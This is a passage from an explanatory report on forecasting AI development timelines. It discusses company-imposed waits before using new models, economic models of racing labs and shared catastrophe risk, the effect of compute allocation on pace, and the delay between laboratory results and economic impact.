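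Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to build later ones, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). In the graph with a copy for each period, this adds two weeks to the arrow from a new model to the research on its successor. The wait would lengthen a six-month generation by up to 8% and a one-month generation by up to 47%. The effect is smaller if the previous model can do most of the same research in the meantime. Amodei has recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would slow fast feedback much more.

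Local opposition can also hold development back. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. A modeller can add a node for permission to build, but the order in which AI gains skills doesn't help estimate when that permission will be granted.

### Models in which companies choose their pace

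Economists have begun to model these decisions instead of entering them as delays. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) covers the period from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning the market but adds to a risk of catastrophe that all the companies share. In the model, three racing companies get through the period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule that serves their joint interest.

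The 18-month figure is an input that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He assumes that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and he adjusts the strength of the competition to match. In the scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if development goes at full speed. The 69-month figure depends on these inputs, and Gan describes the numbers as illustrative.

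The way research responds to compute in the model is more useful for thinking about pauses:

pace = research productivity × √(research share × total compute)

Productivity rises as AI improves, and total compute doubles every six months. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the period by only about four months, from 18 to 22.1, because the compute left for research keeps growing. Stretching the period to 69 months would require a research share of less than 0.1% under the same formula. A graph-maker who assumed that halving the compute halves the speed would greatly overestimate the delay. Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

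A companion paper, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), shows that even a known decision can affect the dates in different ways. New capabilities arrive later if a company takes compute for additional safety research from capability research, but not if it takes the compute from serving customers. Revising a graph after a company doubles its safety research therefore requires knowing where the compute came from.

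Models like these let incentives affect a graph's dates, but they require further assumptions about what companies want and how they judge risk. The AI Futures Project instead forecasts how fast AI could develop if nobody slowed it down, which requires fewer assumptions. That kind of forecast is more useful to an official deciding whether to impose a delay than to one who needs to know when a product will arrive.

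### From the laboratory to the workplace

Anthropic's recent speed-up came from internal models that the public couldn't use. The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 for the speed-up, and METR's figure was higher because it included new, unreleased models. A forecaster who dates capabilities by public releases will therefore miss some of the most recent progress.

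The delay between release and economic effect can be much longer. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These figures don't measure how much firms use AI. A firm whose staff use it every day may still produce no more than before, for example because customers or regulators take as long as ever to approve the work.

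A modeller can give separate nodes to the laboratory result, the public release, regular use and the economic effect. The arrows between them are easier to justify than most, because people can't use a product before they have access to it. The delays are hard to estimate and may differ greatly between kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress could accelerate on tasks that are easy to check, such as improving algorithms, without accelerating on the broader skills on which most of the economy depends. In that case, a labour ministry could learn little from rapid progress at an AI company about when office jobs will change, and would need to measure the delay in offices.
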